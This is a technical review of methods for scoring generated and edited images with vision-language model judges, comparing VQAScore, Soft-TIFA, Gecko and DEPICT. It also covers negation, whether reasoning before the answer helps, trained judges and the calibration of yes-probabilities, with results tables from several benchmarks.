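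Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model judges images too strictly when the prompt is long, because there are more chances for small discrepancies that people would forgive. Splitting the prompt into a short summary and up to three detailed parts raised Q-Eval-Score from 0.591 to 0.620. For the detailed parts, they used the probability of "yes", as in VQAScore. They didn't test VQAScore on a newer backbone, so we can't tell how much of its weakness on long prompts would remain with one.

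### Ranking generators instead of images

Benchmarks usually compare generators by averaging the scores of many images. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, VQAScore's ranking of image generators had a rank correlation of 0.385 with the human ranking, compared with 0.617 for CLIPScore and 0.764 for BLIP2Score, both with their default weights. Yet VQAScore matched human ratings of individual images much better than either. Averaging cancels random errors but not a consistent preference for one generator's style, so a judge with such a preference can rank generators badly even if it ranks images reasonably well. The correlations for generator rankings are based on only about a dozen generators, so a few swaps in the ranking could change them a lot.

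Lin and colleagues got a better result when they ranked six image generators by average VQAScore. The order was consistent with the human ratings on both basic and advanced prompts. But the average VQAScores were closer together than the human ratings. On basic prompts, DALL-E 3 scored 0.90 and Midjourney v6 scored 0.87, though people rated them 4.3 and 3.9 out of 5. From the worst generator to the best, the human ratings covered 30% of their scale and the VQAScores only 12%. Similar average VQAScores therefore don't mean people would find the generators equally good.

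Wei and colleagues criticise VQAScore for measuring only roughly how well an image matches its prompt. They support this with example images rather than a correlation with human ratings, and they describe the version that uses CLIP-FlanT5. Their criticism is consistent with *GenAI-Bench*, which found that VQAScore overlooks small details, but it doesn't show that written answers from the same model would catch those details.

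Different scores can also rank images differently when they come from the same model. On GenAI-Bench, Ramos and colleagues compared VQAScore with their own score, which is built from many small questions, using Qwen3.5-27B for both. Their overall correlations with human ratings were similar (0.698 and 0.671, respectively), but the two scores ordered 19% of the image pairs differently. On those pairs, VQAScore matched the raters' ordering 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

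## Is it better to ask one question or many?

For a whole-prompt score, we ask the judge once whether the image shows everything in the prompt. For a decomposed score, we ask about each detail separately and then combine the answers. Both can use yes-probabilities, so we can compare one question with many without also changing how we read each answer.

### Soft-TIFA and its two averages

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 800 prompts built from templates, such as "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep". Each object, attribute, count and relation in a prompt is an *atom*. This example has five atoms, and other prompts have between three and ten. Because the prompts come from templates, a program can write exactly one question per atom.

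Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, takes the probability *p*ᵢ that the judge gives to the expected answer to each of the *N* questions. It then averages these probabilities in one of two ways:

arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N) / *N*

geometric mean = (*p*₁ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

Suppose the probabilities for three questions are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The arithmetic mean is 0.67 and the geometric mean is 0.45. An image with 0.67 on all three questions would get 0.67 from both means. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of details that are right. A single failed detail lowers the geometric mean more, so Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole image is right.

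The geometric mean is a lenient estimate when prompts are long. If nine answers have a probability of 0.95 and a tenth has 0.10, the geometric mean is still 0.76, though a person who requires every detail would reject the image. This may partly explain why images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6% on the geometric mean when people accepted only 31.0% of them. The arithmetic mean, at 82.8%, was much closer to the share of atoms that people marked as correct, which was 84.4%.

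The geometric mean is also sensitive to overconfident mistakes. If the 0.10 in our first example falls to 0.001, the arithmetic mean drops only from 0.67 to 0.63, but the geometric mean drops from 0.45 to 0.10. A judge that is confidently wrong about one detail can therefore give a good image a very low score.

Developers of image generators use both averages. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the geometric mean as GenEval 2's main score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both averages and has a second judge answer the same questions as a check.

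### Agreement with people on GenEval 2

Human annotators ticked the atoms that each image showed correctly, and an image was labeled correct only if every atom was ticked. The table gives each method's AUROC against these labels.

| Backbone | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.898 | 0.870 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
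| Qwen3-VL | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| GPT-4o | 0.866 | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.906 |

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean does best on all three Qwen models, but its lead over VQAScore shrinks from 0.060 on the oldest to 0.021 on the newest. With GPT-4o, VQAScore is slightly ahead. Kamath and colleagues caution that it's unclear exactly what GPT-4o's interface returns as token probabilities.

They also found that VQAScore's AUROC fell on images from generators released after the judge, while Soft-TIFA's fell less. They suggest that a change in image style matters less when each question is simple. If so, a list of questions is most useful when the judge is old or weak, which would also fit the shrinking lead.

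These results seem to contradict those on GenAI-Bench, where the single question did much better than the list. One likely reason is that people judged the images differently. On GenEval 2 they went through a checklist much like the judge's questions, and an image with one wrong atom counted as wrong. On GenAI-Bench they gave one overall rating, and a small discrepancy lowered the rating by only a point.

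### Gecko and the form of the human ratings

An earlier method, Gecko, allows a partial test of this explanation. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, and also collected human judgments in four forms, including overall ratings and answers to lists of questions. In Gecko, a language model marks every word in the prompt that an image can show, then writes a question and an expected answer for each. Another model removes questions that the prompt doesn't support. For each remaining question, Gecko computes a soft score by dividing the judge's score for the expected answer by the sum of its scores for all possible answers.

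When Wiles and colleagues changed TIFA one step at a time, the Pearson correlation with overall ratings on one of their two prompt sets rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with soft scores based on probabilities, and to 0.51 with bad questions filtered out. Filtering therefore helped about as much as soft scores. Ramos and colleagues used a newer model to write the questions and found that filtering lowered the rank correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.668 to 0.642, probably because fewer of the questions were bad to begin with.

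When both methods ran on Gemini Flash, Gecko's rank correlation with overall human ratings was slightly higher than VQAScore's on both prompt sets (0.58 against 0.54 on the first, and 0.59 against 0.57 on the second). At choosing the better of two images, each method led on one set. When people answered lists of questions instead of giving an overall rating, Gecko's lead over VQAScore grew from 0.02 to 0.07 on the second set but shrank from 0.04 to 0.03 on the first. The way people were asked to judge the images may therefore explain part of the difference between GenEval 2 and GenAI-Bench, but the evidence is mixed.

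### When "no" is the right answer

In many question lists, "yes" counts as the right answer to every question. Ramos and colleagues call this the *fixed-yes assumption*. For the prompt "a kitchen with no people", the list might include "Is there a person?". A faithful image gets a yes-probability near 0, and an image with a cook gets one near 1. The wrong image therefore gets the higher score, and a more accurate judge widens the gap.

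Negation matters in practice because generators are bad at it. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on prompts such as "a non-red cup", and nine did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one.

On NegBench, where a judge picks the right caption out of four, the right answer was "no" for 87% of the questions for purely negated captions. With Qwen3.5-27B, the fixed-yes list chose the right caption 3% of the time when that caption was negated, and 5% when it combined something present with something absent. Accuracy was only 48% even when the right caption was purely positive, because a false caption such as "a kitchen with no table" can produce the question "Is there a table?", which also gets a confident "yes".

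The single question avoids the problem because it includes the negation. VQAScore's accuracy was between 81% and 89% on all three kinds of caption.

Ramos and colleagues instructed the question writer to phrase everything positively, so negated captions were almost certain to produce questions whose right answer is "no". This put the fixed-yes rule at a disadvantage. But DSG, which writes its own questions, also chose correctly only 11% of the time on negated captions.

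Soft scores don't inherently have this problem either. The Soft-TIFA formula allows any expected answer, but the version that Ramos and colleagues tested always expects "yes". The difference doesn't show up on GenEval 2 because its prompts contain no negation. People rated four images for "a bridge with no cars on it" at or near the top of the scale. Gecko, which writes an expected answer with each question, scored them between 0.91 and 0.96, while DSG gave each one 0.25.

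### DEPICT's repair, step by step

DEPICT, the method of Ramos and colleagues, gets the expected answer from the prompt itself:

1. The backbone writes a list of yes/no questions from the prompt.
2. It answers each question from the image, which gives the probabilities *p*ᵥ for "yes" and *n*ᵥ for "no".
3. It answers the same question from the prompt alone, without the image, which gives *p*ₜ and *n*ₜ.
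4. The agreement on each question is *a* = *p*ᵥ*p*ₜ + *n*ᵥ*n*ₜ.
5. Each question gets the weight *w* = |*p*ₜ − *n*ₜ|, and the decomposed score is the weighted average of the agreements.
6. The final score is the plain average of the decomposed score and VQAScore.

*a* is the probability that a "yes" or "no" drawn at random from the image's probabilities matches one drawn separately from the prompt's. When the prompt clearly implies one answer, *a* is almost the same as the image's probability for that answer.

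The table shows this calculation for the kitchen example, with invented numbers. All the probability is on "yes" and "no", so *n* = 1 − *p*.

| Question | "Yes" from the prompt | Weight | "Yes" from the empty kitchen | Agreement | "Yes" from the kitchen with a cook | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a kitchen? | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Is there a person? | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
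| Is there a window? | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

For the question about a person, the empty kitchen's agreement is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. The fixed-yes rule would give it 0.05. Over all three questions, the fixed-yes rule gives the empty kitchen 0.36 and the kitchen with a cook 0.67, so the wrong image scores higher. DEPICT's decomposed scores are 0.93 for the empty kitchen and 0.51 for the kitchen with a cook. If VQAScore gives the empty kitchen 0.85, that image's final score is (0.93 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.89.

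The prompt doesn't mention a window, so the agreement on the window question is close to 0.5 whatever the image shows. The question's low weight keeps it from pulling every score towards 0.5. Without weights, the empty kitchen would score 0.79.

The weights matter little in practice, because the prompt determines the answers to nearly all the questions. Adding the weights raised the rank correlation on GenAI-Bench from 0.668 to 0.671. The "no" half of the agreement formula matters much more. Accuracy on NegBench was 66.4% with *p*ᵥ*p*ₜ alone and 88.3% with the full formula.

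### What merging adds

The table compares the methods on Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns are rank correlations with human ratings, and the last two are accuracies.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground group score | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question (VQAScore) | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Many questions, fixed yes | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
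| Many questions, agreement | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 65.8% | 88.3% |
| DEPICT (merged) | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

On NegBench, the agreement rule raises the score for question lists from 19.1% to 88.3%, but a single question already reaches 84.7%, so most of the gain comes from fixing a fault that only question lists have. The rule changes almost nothing on TIFA160 and lowers the correlation on RichHF-18K.

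The merged score has the highest correlation on all three sets of human ratings, but its lead over the next-best method in the table is clearly larger than chance only on GenAI-Bench (0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.028). Merging brings no gain on Winoground.

Merging helps because the two scores make different mistakes. On the 19% of GenAI-Bench pairs that they order differently, the merged score agrees with the raters 60% of the time, compared with 53% for VQAScore. Over all pairs, merging improves agreement by only about 1.3 percentage points.

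Ramos and colleagues also tried averaging VQAScore with the fixed-yes list instead of using the agreement rule. The average did just as well on TIFA160 (0.780) and slightly better on RichHF-18K (0.675), but it brought no gain on GenAI-Bench, and accuracy on NegBench fell to 62.2%. Someone whose prompts never say what should be absent could therefore use the simpler average.

The results largely hold on other models. Across eleven backbone models and five test sets, DEPICT was significantly worse than the best simpler method in only one of 55 comparisons, on GenAI-Bench with Gemma-4-12B.

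Asking many questions takes longer. DEPICT takes 0.492 seconds per image-prompt pair, while VQAScore takes 0.099. For the 9,600 images of GenAI-Bench, that would be about 79 minutes instead of 16. Most of DEPICT's time goes to writing the questions. These questions, and the answers based on the prompt alone, only have to be generated once per prompt. The measurement used one image per prompt, so the difference per image is smaller when comparing many images made from the same prompt.

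### Which prompts suit which method?

A single question does better than a list when the meaning of a sentence depends on how its parts fit together. On Winoground, where two captions contain the same words, it scores about ten points higher. It also does better on GenAI-Bench prompts with counts (0.596 against 0.534 for the fixed-yes list). Lists do relatively well on the simpler prompts of TIFA160 and the templated prompts of GenEval 2, where each detail can be checked separately.

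Marjit and colleagues object that a single probability can miss a fault in one part of the image. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested a similar concern in *Where Does Composition Break?* by changing one detail in a caption, such as "sofa" to "chair", and checking whether a model preferred the correct version. They tested each change in the full caption and in a short sentence about that detail alone. The four generative models, scored by the probability of "yes", were almost as accurate with the full caption as with the short sentence.

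Long captions were still harder for the models. Each type of detail became harder to check as the caption included more details of that type, while adding other types had little effect. This suggests there is more reason to split up the question for a prompt with six objects than for one with two objects, two colours and two relations. However, Gandhi and colleagues compared captions for real photographs, and a drop in score large enough to separate two captions may be too small to separate two generated images that also differ in other ways.

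Asking a list of questions helps more with written verdicts than with yes-probabilities. *VisExMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) compared written scores for the whole caption with written checks of its separate claims. On Qwen3.5-4B, checking the claims separately raised the Winoground group score from 28.2% to 49.0%. When Ramos and colleagues used yes-probabilities on the same model, one question reached 66.2% and the fixed-yes list reached 52.0%. This is probably because several written answers together give a finer-grained score than one written rating, whereas a single probability is already fine-grained.

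Splitting the prompt into questions doesn't guarantee that a judge catches subtle errors. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, had four generators draw simple shapes under strict conditions, such as every cube having a sphere behind it. They ran Soft-TIFA on GPT-4o and had GPT-4o rate the images from 1 to 5. Both methods had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92 on images from the two weaker generators, which often had missing or deformed objects. On images from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.68, not far above chance.

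Abraham and colleagues attribute this to subtle mistakes, such as a reversed relation. But in about 60% of GPT-Image-2's failed images, the only error was the number of objects, so the judge must also have miscounted. A newer judge might do better. The researchers also didn't test scoring each of these images with one yes-probability.

### Finding the fault

Asking separate questions can help a person see why a model preferred one image over another. One GenAI-Bench prompt asks for a scroll lit by two crystals. People rated the DALL-E 3 image 5 and the Midjourney image 4, but DEPICT preferred the Midjourney image. DEPICT's scores differed most on whether the crystals light the scroll, with 0.98 for Midjourney and 0.35 for DALL-E 3. Someone who disagrees can check the lighting and overrule that one answer. VQAScore also preferred the Midjourney image, but its overall scores of 0.95 and 0.69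 don't show why.

Roy and colleagues make this easier by marking the region of the image that belongs to each claim. Their evaluator fixes the scores before it writes its explanation, so the explanation can't change them.

Asking a list of questions also helps to find faults in the judge. When Kamath and colleagues broke down the Soft-TIFA scores by skill, most followed the human judgments, but for verbs such as "chasing" the judge's scores averaged 31%, compared with 65% from people. A developer who relied on the judge would have thought the generators much worse at depicting actions than they were.

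DEPICT's agreement score can miss one kind of fault because the same model answers from both the image and the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a chessboard and the generated board has seven rows. If the question is whether the board has eight rows, the model may answer "yes" both times because chessboards normally have eight, without counting the rows in the image. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95, the agreement is 0.92. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each set of answers, but this would require running two models and would help only if they didn't make the same mistake.

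## Does reasoning before the answer help?

We usually read a yes-probability after a single pass over the image and the question. Many models can write out their reasoning first. A judge might list the eggs in a picture and count them by colour before it answers "yes" or "no". We can still read the probability of "yes" where the answer begins, but it now also depends on the text the judge has written.

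### One argument per run

Let *x* be the image with its question, and *r* the reasoning. A single run gives us P(yes | *x*, *r*) for one particular *r*. To reflect all the arguments the judge might have written, we would need the average

average yes-probability = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) × P(yes | *x*, *r*)

Suppose the judge argues that image A matches the prompt in 90% of runs, and that image B does in 70%. After a favourable argument the probability of "yes" is 0.99, and after an unfavourable one it is 0.02. Averaged over many runs, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.70, so A ranks higher. But a single run gives each image either 0.99 or 0.02. With one run per image, A ranks above B 27% of the time, B ranks above A 7% of the time, and they tie 66% of the time. In practice the tied scores would differ in some later decimal, but that difference would depend largely on how the judge happened to word its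 argument.

If the judge writes its reasoning with greedy decoding, the result is repeatable but depends on a single chain of reasoning. The average yes-probability over several sampled chains can also differ from the yes-probability without reasoning, because writing out the steps can lead the judge to a different conclusion.

Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing on text answers rated from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over the ratings fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.8 to 0.5.

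The explanation also made expected ratings less accurate in most cases. Across the scoring tests that used expected ratings, the version without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's expected ratings picked the better answer 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. With an explanation, the accuracy of GPT-4o's expected ratings fell slightly, from 88.0% to 87.4%, while the accuracy of its parsed ratings rose from 84.0% to 85.1%.

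The exception was asking directly which of two answers was better, where the smaller models did much worse without reasoning. One 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one of the two benchmarks. These are 2024 models judging text, so the figures may not carry over to current image judges.

### Ranking many images or choosing between two captions

In October 2026, Ramos and colleagues tested reasoning on images by having Qwen3.5-27B answer the same questions with reasoning on and off. They used all 400 Winoground examples and subsets of 600 GenAI-Bench images and 400 NegBench items. In the merged score, "on" means the model reasoned before every answer.

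| Score | Reasoning | Winoground group score | GenAI-Bench rank correlation | NegBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole prompt | off | 75.5% | 0.712 | 85.8% |
| | on | 78.2% | 0.664 | 84.4% |
| Many questions, agreement | off | 65.7% | 0.659 | 89.7% |
| | on | 66.2% | 0.607 | 85.2% |
| Merged (DEPICT) | off | 74.5% | 0.727 | 88.6% |
| | on | 80.0% | 0.677 | 86.1% |

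Reasoning before the answer lowered the correlation with human ratings by about 0.05 for all three scores. On Winoground, it raised the whole-prompt score by 2.7 points, or 11 examples, which could partly be chance. The merged score rose by 5.5 points.

Ramos and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to ties. Reasoning makes the model commit to an answer, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1, so more images get the same score. In the extreme case, a judge gives only 0 or 1. If it never scores a worse image above a better one, and no two human ratings tie, its rank correlation with those ratings is √(3*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of images it scores 1. The correlation is 0.87 if that share is half and 0.69 if it is 80%.

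Winoground doesn't require such gradations because each photograph has one right caption and one wrong one, so scores of 0.99 and 0.01 are as good as 0.6 and 0.4. Extreme scores cause trouble mainly when both captions get the same one. The judge rejected both captions, leaving two low scores that were nearly tied, for 18.5% of the photographs without reasoning and 7.4% with it. The merged score gained more because reasoning also made its two components fail on different examples more often.

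Ties may not be the only reason for the lower correlation on GenAI-Bench. Reasoning may also lead a judge to reject an image over a small discrepancy when people would still rate it 4 out of 5. Averaging many runs would break the ties but wouldn't correct this strictness. Ramos and colleagues don't report a test that separates the two causes. They leave reasoning off in DEPICT to keep the scores graded and to avoid the extra computation of generating the text.

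### Edited images with and without reasoning

*UNIWORLD-V2* varied reasoning and readout separately. Its test used 800 edited images from 200 pairs of an original image and an instruction. For each item, three annotators saw two edits of the same original and chose the better one or called them equal. A label counted if at least two annotators agreed. If all three disagreed, two more people judged the item, and items that still had less than 60% agreement were discarded. The table shows how often each scoring method agreed with the human choice.

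| | Rating parsed from text | Expected rating from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 60.8% | 74.7% |
| Brief reasoning first | 62.4% | 63.4% |

Using the probabilities instead of the parsed rating added 13.9 points without reasoning, but only 1.0 point with it. We would expect this if reasoning concentrates nearly all the probability on one rating, since the probability-weighted average rating is then almost the same as the written one.

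The researchers suggest another explanation, that a model writing a long justification can be swayed by its own text and pay less attention to visual details. If this were the main cause, the parsed ratings should have become worse too, but they improved by 1.6 points. The explanation could still be right, because reasoning may also have reduced the number of tied ratings, hiding some loss of accuracy.

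Assuming about 194 pairs again, the expected rating agreed with people on 22 fewer pairs with reasoning than without it, and the parsed rating agreed on 3 more. Only the first difference is large enough to take seriously. The scales may also have differed, since the researchers describe the parsed rating without reasoning as running from 1 to 5 and the other three as running from 0 to 5. They chose the expected rating without reasoning as the score for training their image editor. This score also did better than UnifiedReward, a model trained specifically for such judgments, which agreed with people 65.5% of the time.

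### When the judge has to work something out

Some faults are hard to recognise in one step. To judge whether a watch sits correctly on a runner's wrist, a model has to work out which way the face should point and then check the picture. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), a study of text models, offers a possible reason why reasoning could help. A direct answer has to express the result of a chain of deductions in one token, while written reasoning spreads the deductions over many tokens. The researchers call this connection speculative.

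Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, tested judges on edits of this kind, where a generator has to insert an object from one image into a scene from another. Their method has the judge check its own reasoning:

1. An evaluator, Qwen3-VL-8B, rates the edit from 1 to 5 on one criterion and gives a short reason. It does this five times.
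2. A verifier, which can be the same model, checks each reason against the images and accepts or rejects it.
3. The score for the criterion is the average of the ratings whose reasons passed. If the verifier fails, the average of all five ratings is used instead.
4. The final score is the geometric mean over five criteria: fidelity to the object, fidelity to the scene, how naturally the two fit together, compliance with the instruction, and visual quality.

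In the watch example, the watch face was turned sideways, so the runner couldn't have read it. The direct, averaged and probability-weighted ratings of the image were all between 4.4 and 5. Several of the evaluator's five reasons also praised the edit, but the verifier rejected them and kept the one that mentioned the orientation, which gave the image a score of 3.

The table compares the methods on the researchers' measure of human agreement.

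| Method | Human agreement |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about all five criteria at once | 0.473 |
| Separate criteria, direct rating | 0.578 |
| Separate criteria, one reasoned rating | 0.629 |
| Probability-weighted rating, as in *UNIWORLD-V2* | 0.643 |
| Average of five reasoned ratings | 0.659 |
| Evaluation, then verification | 0.707 |

Reasoning clearly improved the written ratings here, as long as the judge considered one criterion at a time. But the probability-weighted rating still did slightly better than a written rating from a single round of reasoning. The judge had to reason several times to beat it, and most of the advantage came from checking the reasons.

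Miao and colleagues conclude that probability-based scores do poorly on criteria that require deduction. Their main evidence comes from training generators with each score and having a larger model, Qwen3.5-plus, rate the results. The generator trained with probabilities scored 4.02 out of 5 on fidelity to the object, and the one trained with verified ratings from the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 4.36. On how naturally the object fits the scene, which covers problems like the watch, they differed by only 0.09. The verified ratings therefore seem better overall, but the differences across criteria don't clearly show that deduction is the reason.

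More reasoning isn't always better. When the researchers replaced the evaluator with a model that reasons at length, the trained generator got worse. They think long reasoning leads the evaluator to rely on its own text instead of the image, and *UNIWORLD-V2* tentatively gives the same explanation.

How much reasoning helps may also depend on the judge's size. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests whether multimodal judges follow specific criteria, found that turning on reasoning helped small models more than large ones. At around 30 billion parameters, it did not significantly improve InternVL3.5. It helped Qwen3-VL on tasks with verifiable reasoning but slightly hurt it on open-ended ones. These judges apparently evaluated other models' answers, so this is only indirect evidence about judging generated images.

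### Gains from training or from reasoning?

Researchers also train judges to reason, and these judges often beat untrained ones by a wide margin. To tell how much of the gain comes from the reasoning, we need to compare them with judges trained on the same data to answer directly.

Much of this comparison comes from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* by Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026). They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B on the same six tasks. One learned to give a one-word answer. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its reasoning and an answer 20 times per question and received a reward for correct answers in the right format. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two possible answers, for image safety and for the four tasks where prompt match or the image's plausibility matters most.

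| Task | Untrained | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match (SeeTRUE) | 80.0 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Prompt match (ImageReward) | 55.1 | 63.3 | 65.0 |
| Naturalness | 68.0 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Rationality | 64.8 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Safety | 72.8 | 89.5 | 85.2 |

Over all six tasks, including technical quality, the untrained judge averaged 67.3, the direct judge 79.9 and the reasoning judge 79.7. Nearly all of the gain came with training, whether or not the judge reasoned. On the two prompt-match tasks, the reasoning judge scored about 1.5 points higher than the direct judge.

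Reasoning looked more useful when the task changed. Wu and colleagues asked both judges, which had learned to assess one image at a time, to choose the better of two. On prompt match, the direct judge scored 55.8, the untrained model 59.4 and the reasoning judge 60.6. On safety, the direct judge scored 49.4, the untrained model 73.1 and the reasoning judge 82.2. But the two judges also differed in their training method, and no version combined reinforcement learning with direct answers, so we can't tell whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning made the reasoning judge more adaptable. The study also used only written verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the direct judge's yes-probabilities would have done better.

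*ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge of edited images that writes detailed explanations. The method's name can be misleading, because the scores come from a small network that takes as input the model's internal state before the model has written anything. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 backbone, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.496 without training, 0.844 after reinforcement learning alone, 0.903 after training on human ratings and good explanations, and 0.932 after both.

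The written reasoning comes after these scores, so it can't have influenced them. Learning to explain may still have improved the internal state that the scores are based on, but Chen and colleagues don't compare their judge with one trained on the ratings alone. *VR-Thinker* (2025), a judge for video, uses images during its reasoning, which is meant to keep visual details from being forgotten. Its gain in accuracy also combines two effects, those of this framework and of three stages of training.

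### What averaging recovers

Averaging several reasoned verdicts recovers some of the gradation that a single run loses. In our example with images A and B, one run per image ranks them correctly 27% of the time. With five runs per image, the share of favourable answers ranks them correctly 66% of the time, ties them 24% and reverses them 10%. But this requires ten reasoned answers to compare two images.

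This calculation assumes that the judge is more likely to write a favourable argument for the better image. If the judge makes the same mistake in nearly every run, averaging the runs does not remove it. Miao and colleagues found signs of this in 500 edited images. A single run gave a reason supported by the image 70% of the time. If runs were independent, at least one of five would do so 99.8% of the time, but the actual figure was 89%. The judge tended to repeat similar errors on difficult edits.

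In Miao and colleagues' test, averaging five ratings raised agreement with human ratings from 0.629 to 0.659. That is only 0.016 higher than the probability-weighted rating, which needs no written reasoning. Verification added another 0.048. With five criteria, the full method takes 25 reasoned ratings and five checks per image. They report little extra waiting time because they ran the judge alongside the generator's training, but the method still requires the extra computation.

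### Access to probabilities in commercial models

For commercial models, the choice also depends on whether the provider returns token probabilities. A provider may return them for text-only requests but not for requests with images, or for direct answers but not after hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues read GPT-4o's probabilities after it had written a visible explanation, but their requests contained only text. In other studies, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash Preview returned probabilities for requests with images or video, while Claude Opus 5.5 returned only its answer.

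These examples may not apply to each provider's newest model, since access to probabilities can change between versions. A test request should therefore include an image and use the same reasoning setting as the planned evaluation. If the interface returns probabilities only when reasoning is off, we can use a small set of human-rated images to compare those probabilities with the average of several reasoned verdicts.

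## Are yes-probabilities calibrated?

A yes-probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance that people would accept the image only if the judge is calibrated, so that people accept about 90% of the images it scores near 0.9. A judge can rank images well without being calibrated. For example, if a judge gives every matching image 0.99 and every non-matching image 0.90, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but people reject all the images scored 0.90.

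A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still not rank any image above another. This happens, for example, if people accept 70% of the images and the judge gives every image a yes-probability of 0.7.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). We sort the images into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with the share of its images that raters accept, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

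ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × | accepted share in bin *b* − average score in bin *b* |

where *n*_b is the number of images in the bin and *n* the total. Suppose a judge scores 100 images near 0.9 and another 100 near 0.2. Raters accept 70 of the images scored near 0.9, a gap of 0.2, and 25 of those scored near 0.2, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which studies models that predict human preferences, uses this form. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a more common form, which bins cases by the probability of the model's more likely answer and compares that probability with accuracy. For a yes/no judge, the common form can hide a yes-bias. Suppose raters accept 80 of 100 images scored 0.9 and none of 100 images scored 0.1. The scores in both groups are 0.1 too high. But the judge's more likely answer has a probability of 90%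 in all 200 cases and is right in 180 of them, so this version of the ECE is zero.

The result also depends on the number of bins. Even a perfectly calibrated score would show an average gap of nearly 0.04 by chance in a bin of 100 images with a true acceptance rate of 70%.

A score with a low ECE may still not be useful. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence that Qwen2-VL-2B stated in words with its internal confidence on the same answers. On clean images, the plots of accuracy against confidence looked the same for both. But the internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92, while the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance. The model was usually right and almost always confident, which is enough for a low ECE.

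### What should the probability match?

Raters disagree, so we have to define what it means for people to accept an image. If three of five raters accept it, the acceptance rate is 0.6, but the majority label is "accepted".

Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would accept each image in some group. A judge that gives each image a score of 0.6 matches that share. But a majority vote among five raters would accept about 68% of the images, and larger panels would accept more, so the judge looks underconfident when measured against majority labels.

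Pavlovic describes a stricter standard for tasks on which people disagree. It requires the probability for each image to match the share of raters who accept that image. Checking this takes many raters per image. Computing the ECE takes fewer, because even one vote per image gives an unbiased estimate of the accepted share within a bin.

The choice matters less for small factual questions. In *KnowVis* (2026), five annotators labelled 288 yes/no checklist items about generated images and split three to two on only 21 of them.

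A mean rating isn't a probability. Suppose every rater gives an image 4 out of 5. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean is 0.75, but that isn't the share of raters who accept the image. That share is 1 if "accept" means a rating of 4 or more, and 0 if it means a 5. Anyone who claims that a judge is calibrated against ratings from 1 to 5 therefore needs to state the cut-off.

### Raw scores are often extreme

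Ramos and colleagues found that VQAScore is nearly binary on Qwen3-VL-4B, with most images in the lowest or highest bin. They also plotted the scores for Qwen3.5-27B but don't describe them as near-binary, so those scores are presumably more spread out, though the paper doesn't quantify the spread.

Scores close to 0 or 1 can still rank images, because scores in the same bin can differ, as 0.995 and 0.9995 do. On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore matched human ratings more closely with Qwen3-VL-4B than with its original backbone.

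An even spread of scores doesn't show calibration either. On Qwen3.5-27B, DEPICT gives 60% to 64% of images a score between 0.2 and 0.8. But each score is an average over several questions, and such averages tend to fall in the middle whether or not they match how often people accept the image.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports worse calibration on ordinary questions about photographs. All 2,000 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell into the top confidence bin. The average confidence was 0.999 and the accuracy was 55.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.443. A pass mark below 0.999 would have accepted every answer. The researchers suspect the overconfidence is partly due to how they combined the token probabilities of short answers.

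### Direct measurements are scarce

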